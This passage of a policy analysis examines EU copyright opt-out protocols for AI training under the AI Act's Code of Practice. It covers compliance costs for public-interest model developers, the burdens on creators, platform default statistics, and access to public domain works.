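Measure 1.3 of the Code commits signatories to following robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols that an international or European standards organisation has adopted. While standards are still in development, signatories must also follow protocols that are state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level.

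The Commission opened those discussions with a survey that ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission planned to hold two workshops, then publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years. The list would be a step towards COMMUNIA's standard identifiers, but would not itself create a shared vocabulary or a registry.

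The survey asked about seven tools from a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Open Future's answers and Keller's brief suggest that none of them was close to being widely adopted:

| Tool | Condition in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| TDMRep | In limited use, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA's data mining entries | In limited use, although C2PA itself was spreading |
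| ai.txt | Apparently abandoned |
| Do Not Train registry | Apparently abandoned |
| TDM·AI, which uses ISCC codes | Not yet in use |
| JPEG Trust | Not an opt-out tool |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Not an opt-out tool |

The survey did not list Content Signals or Really Simple Licensing, which came too late for the study. These assessments are Open Future's and do not bind COMMUNIA.

The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission delayed the second, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026). Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), is a technology trade group and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. The survey's eligibility rules admit rightsholders' associations and don't mention technology ones, but they also admit every AI developer that has signed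 the Code, so the industry could still take part.

CCIA considers robots.txt the only mature option and wants the Commission to wait for the IETF to improve it. It argues that TDMRep adds nothing useful and can create contradictions, for example when a site reserves all TDM in one file and allows OpenAI's crawler in another. It also opposes using a C2PA-based protocol to attach opt-outs to individual files. Besides the known problem that metadata gets stripped from files, CCIA points out that anyone can alter it and that a record of where a picture came from does not prove who owns the copyright.

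The contradiction is a problem, and any list with more than one protocol needs a rule for which signal prevails. But the point about ownership also applies to robots.txt, since a site's operator may not own its content. Relying on robots.txt alone would also leave copies of a photograph on other sites uncovered. Waiting for the IETF could take a long time, because its working group had agreed on little by the end of 2025.

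*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, describes the Commission's aim as a list of technically feasible and broadly accepted protocols that developers should respect when crawling. CEPIC's members have an interest in protocols that apply to individual files, because they license pictures for use on other people's sites.

In a non-binding report of March 2026, Parliament asked for the EUIPO to manage opt-outs. A permanent public body would be less likely than a start-up to shut down and lose everyone's entries, but it would still need a common vocabulary and a way to verify ownership. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons still counted the lack of an agreed standard among the problems with Article 4, and by early December the Commission did not appear to have published its list.

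Even a published list would not settle every case, because Measure 1.3 preserves the right to opt out in any other appropriate manner. A developer could follow every protocol on the list and still infringe the rights of someone who used a different one. The Munich court rejected Suno's defence that it had complied with the AI Act, citing the Code's warning that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

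## Who bears the cost of opt-outs, and what happens to public domain and openly licensed works?

Because there is no complete list of valid opt-outs, a careful developer has to look for every kind. Large companies can do this more easily than publicly funded teams. COMMUNIA commissioned a study of how such teams cope, *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026), which reports on eight interviews with people from six language-model projects and from a repository of publications on climate change. Maria Drabczyk works for Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish think tank, and Alek Tarkowski for Open Future.

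### How public-interest developers treat opt-outs

Two of the projects, Pleias in France and GPT-NL in the Netherlands, do not rely on the TDM exceptions. They train on text that is in the public domain, openly licensed or, in GPT-NL's case, licensed specially for the project. The other five use the exceptions, and four of them describe what they do about opt-outs:

| Project | Exception | Treatment of opt-outs |
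|---|---|---|
| PLLUM, a group of Polish research institutions | Article 4 | Has to respect them |
| SOOFI, a German consortium | Article 4, after starting under Article 3 | Has to respect them, and checks even individual data sources |
| OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium | Article 3 | Respects them by choice, mostly through datasets that already follow robots.txt |
| Climate repository | Article 3 | Respects them by choice, using its own software to look for robots.txt files, terms of use and notices in documents |

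PLLUM could have used the research exception in Article 3, which does not let rightsholders opt out. It chose Article 4 because businesses were also meant to use the finished model, and SOOFI switched to Article 4 for much the same reason. The climate repository's partners believe they qualify for Article 3 but don't want to redo their work if somebody later disagrees.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects using the exceptions chose Article 4, but their profiles place three of the five under Article 3: OpenEuroLLM, the climate repository and the Slovenian project GAMS. They may be counting teams that follow Article 4's rules as a precaution, since one interviewee describes a project that does this. COMMUNIA's *New study*, which announced the results, repeats the stronger claim, saying that public-interest teams "routinely shift" to Article 4.

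As a remedy, COMMUNIA proposes that the law confirm that research organisations may release open models under Article 3. This would help PLLUM and SOOFI, but might change little for the climate repository, which also respects opt-outs to protect its reputation.

### What does compliance cost?

The interviewees' main complaint is that opt-out signals conflict. A site's robots.txt may allow what a notice inside a document forbids, and some restrictions appear only in the terms of use. Some teams check notices by hand, even though the directive envisages machine-readable ones. One interviewee said that filtering out works based on written opt-outs would use a significant part of the whole project's computing budget. This strengthens the case against requiring developers to obey plain-language notices.

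Developers can partly filter content that crawlers collected before the opt-out rules existed, although another interviewee said this was impossible. OpenEuroLLM's team removed domains from older crawls if their robots.txt files refused access. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes applying sites' latest robots.txt rules to earlier crawls. But filtering by domain cannot find copies on other sites, and the Apertus team treated pages as usable when it could not obtain a robots.txt file.

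Drabczyk and Tarkowski did not measure any of these costs. They chose a small number of interviewees, worked for an organisation that campaigns on the issue, and state that their report supports defending the research exceptions. Their one large figure, the €6 million that the HPLT project spent on cleaning web data, illustrates the waste when teams cannot share datasets, not the cost of opt-outs. The study is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common or expensive they are.

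*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without data from sites that had opted out. As of January 2025, respecting opt-outs made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine. These were small models, and the result may not hold for languages such as Slovenian or Dutch, where developers have far less text to spare.

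Asking for permission also takes a lot of time and money. PLLUM needed a dedicated team to negotiate licences, and GAMS took two years to reach an agreement over in-copyright works in Slovenia's National Library. GPT-NL agreed to share revenue with a group of Dutch data providers. This arrangement brought in good material, but it requires the model to earn money.

### A safe harbour without a standard

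Interviewees wanted the law to specify what a valid opt-out looks like. One said that following a set procedure would itself demonstrate good faith. Drabczyk and Tarkowski recommend something different:

- confirmation that AI training counts as TDM under both articles, and that research organisations may publish open models under Article 3
- a right for research institutions to share training datasets
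- protection from copyright claims for researchers and public-interest intermediaries who follow standard compliance procedures in good faith
- a European public training corpus.

COMMUNIA does not recommend an opt-out standard, although its third proposal needs one. Without a standard, nobody can say whether a team that checked robots.txt but ignored photo metadata has done enough to qualify for protection.

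In its June 2026 submission to the Commission, COMMUNIA proposes a more detailed version of this safe harbour. Research, educational and heritage institutions would owe no damages if they reasonably believed their use was lawful, relied in good faith on an exception, or followed recognised procedures for respecting rights. Intentional or reckless infringers would not be protected. COMMUNIA also takes up an idea from Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk (2026), whose academically independent study it funded. An EU advisory body would publish opinions on copyright, and institutions that followed them would be presumed to have acted in good faith unless someone showed otherwise. An opinion on opt-outs could partly make up for the missing standard.

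The safe harbour would shift losses from missed opt-outs to rightsholders, such as a photographer whose opt-out a university overlooked despite following the procedure. That may be reasonable for non-commercial research, but PLLUM's model is also meant for businesses. COMMUNIA's version would not protect start-ups, though they also struggle with opt-outs. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* notes that if many works are opted out, larger firms may be able to find other sources while small ones may not.

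### What does an opt-out ask of a small creator?

A creator first has to know that opt-outs exist. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they were likely or very likely to use it. This supports the objection that an owner's silence does not show indifference. However, the researchers recruited through artists' networks, and many respondents already used software that protects images from AI, so the sample probably overstates how much artists in general object to AI training.

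Knowing about robots.txt is often not enough to be able to use it. Of the 38 artists in the survey who knew about it and had their own sites, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 sites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters of the artists used one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let them edit robots.txt. Of the artists using Squarespace, 17% had switched on its setting to refuse AI crawlers.

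A creator who gets this far may have to repeat the step for each tool. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, refers publishers to thirteen recommended techniques. Even professional publishers rarely combine them. Only 4% of those that block OpenAI's training crawler also have a TDMRep file. Newton-Rex objects that no proposed system lets creators opt out all their works in one step, and that creators do the work while AI companies benefit.

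The European Writers' Council (2026) told evaluators of the directive that the book sector has no functioning general opt-out system. Collecting societies surveyed for the Council of the European Union also reported uncertainty about who has the authority to opt out, so a novelist may not know whether to do it herself or rely on her publisher.

British creators made similar complaints when their government proposed an exception like Article 4. The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "significantly burdensome" and, for large numbers of works, "impossible". Only 3% of respondents supported the proposal, although many responses came from templates, so this was not a representative poll. The government no longer prefers the proposal. CREATe, a British copyright research centre with less at stake than creators, also argues in *Copyright and AI* (2025) that opt-outs are technically difficult,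 raise costs and make it harder for new firms to enter the market, so permission should remain the default outside research.

COMMUNIA's proposed standards and registry would reduce the number of steps creators have to repeat, and more transparency from developers would help creators check whether their opt-outs worked. But artists could still be unaware that they can opt out, or use hosting services that don't let them.

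### Platform defaults

The most recent measurements suggest that hosting services could do more than a standard alone. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The Czech figure is high mainly because Shoptet, a platform for online shops, refuses AI training by default. Without that default, it would be 0.84%.

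Platforms that opted sites out by default had the opt-out on 60% to 95% of their sites, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on. Squarespace's setting is about as simple as an opt-out can be, yet only 0.19% of its sites in the five countries used it.

A simpler tool will not achieve much if creators still have to go looking for it. A default opt-out would reach them, but it would also restrict works whose owners don't mind AI training, which COMMUNIA wants to avoid. Lawenda notes that it is also legally uncertain whether a platform's default counts as the rightsholder's decision. Asking people when they set up a site is better, since it would tell them about the opt-out and record an express choice. Cloudflare already asks a setup question about blocking AI crawlers.

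Popular sites opt out far more often. In Lawenda's data, 31% of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular did so. Other studies count blocked crawlers instead of all opt-outs, so their figures are not directly comparable:

- *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the popular sites it examined blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, whose web archive many developers train on.
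- IPTC found that 41% of about 500 publishers blocked the same crawler, while half blocked no AI crawler at all.
- *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found, in figures that Lawenda cites, that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9% of misinformation sites.

The percentages for ordinary sites are probably too low, because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl and missed many sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% opted out, compared with 2.9% on the list. Even so, professional publishers use opt-outs much more than ordinary site owners. The last comparison also suggests a harm to the public, because models that respect opt-outs lose reliable news more than they lose misinformation.

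### What happens to works that are already free?

Nobody can reserve copyright in a public domain work, so an opt-out has no legal effect on it. But a crawler cannot identify which works on a site are free to use. If a museum blocks AI crawlers from its whole site to protect the photographers whose recent work it hosts, a crawler that complies with the block will also miss the museum's scans of eighteenth-century prints.

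The museum could keep the photographs in a separate folder and block only that folder, but few sites block so selectively. Nearly all the news and misinformation sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that named an AI crawler blocked it from the entire site. A developer could look for the prints elsewhere, but as COMMUNIA pointed out in 2024, no public repository identified public domain and openly licensed works.

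To find works that were free to use, the GPT-NL team kept only pages from Common Crawl's data that carried a CC0 dedication, which waives copyright, or a CC BY licence, which requires only attribution. The team then had to check for errors by hand, because a licence on a page sometimes covered a picture but not the text.

It also left out Wikipedia, which considerably weakened its training data. The share-alike condition in Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. The team could not be sure whether a model or its output counts as an adaptation.

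GPT-NL faced this loss because it relied on licences instead of the TDM exceptions, not because of opt-outs. In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, an independent legal study funded by Open Future, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) conclude that developers may train on share-alike works without accepting the licence's conditions if the TDM exceptions take priority over the licence. They also describe an alternative in which open-licence communities reserve their rights and permit training only if developers share their models on the same terms. The opt-out would help to keep AI models open, but GPT-NL would probably still have to do without Wikipedia because it charges for commercial use of its model.

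### CommonsDB and more selective opt-outs

CommonsDB, a prototype registry with EU funding, could help developers identify works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. Rightsholders and heritage institutions declare the status of works in the registry, which identifies each work by its ISCC code. When declarations conflict, it alerts the institutions concerned rather than deciding the dispute itself (McCarthy and Keller, *CommonsDB Feasibility Study*, 2026). It held about 250,000 declarations in January 2026 and almost 6.5 million by the project's final conference in September. Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled who should run it.

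The registry would not fully solve the museum's problem. A developer needs a copy of a print to compute its code, and a crawler that obeys the museum's robots.txt file never gets one. CommonsDB is more useful for files that a developer already has or can get from another source.

In May 2026, Creative Commons called for "carefully scoped" opt-outs that leave room for research, education and preservation, and said it had proposed additions to the IETF's vocabulary to support them. It warned that tools such as bot blocking treat all machine use alike and so hinder archiving as well as AI training. This is consistent with IPTC's figures, in which 11% of the publishers blocked one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, though they may have had other reasons.

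More selective opt-outs would fit COMMUNIA's position, but another part of Creative Commons' plan fits it less well. Creative Commons is developing a tool that would let libraries and other stewards set conditions on access to openly shared collections, with stricter terms for heavy users and none for public-interest uses. It had already accepted in its *Update on CC signals* (2026) that conditional access is sometimes better than no access. But COMMUNIA wants public domain works to stay free from exclusive control "regardless of the legal mechanism invoked". Charging for the cost of bulk downloads might be compatible with that principle, but restricting what a developer may do with the works afterwards would not be.

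### Public domain books under exclusive contracts

Many public domain books are unavailable because of contracts with Google rather than opt-outs. From the mid-2000s, European libraries let Google scan their old books in return for digital copies, under contracts that restrict bulk use by anyone else. COMMUNIA's *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* (2026) estimates that such contracts restrict the use of at least two million public domain books. This figure counts only books that would be available if exclusivity ended after ten years. Most of the agreements are confidential, and COMMUNIA derived the figure from the starting dates that are known.

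Open Future's *European Books Data Commons feasibility study* (2026), prepared for the Dutch national library and the Europeana Foundation, also gives a figure of two million, based on data from libraries. It estimates that Google's partnerships digitised about 4.5 million volumes in Europe, usually with a 15-year restriction. Under that restriction, other developers must wait until 2029 to use a scan that a library received in 2014. With a ten-year limit, they could have used it from 2024.

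EU law says that such exclusivity should "in general" last no more than ten years, but allows longer periods subject to review. COMMUNIA wants to make ten years a firm maximum and remove the review clause through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A better opt-out standard would not release any of these books, because the obstacle is a contract between a library and a company. Most of them may not need legislation either, because Open Future expects Google to offer all its partner libraries new agreements that shorten the restriction to ten years from the date each library received its copies.
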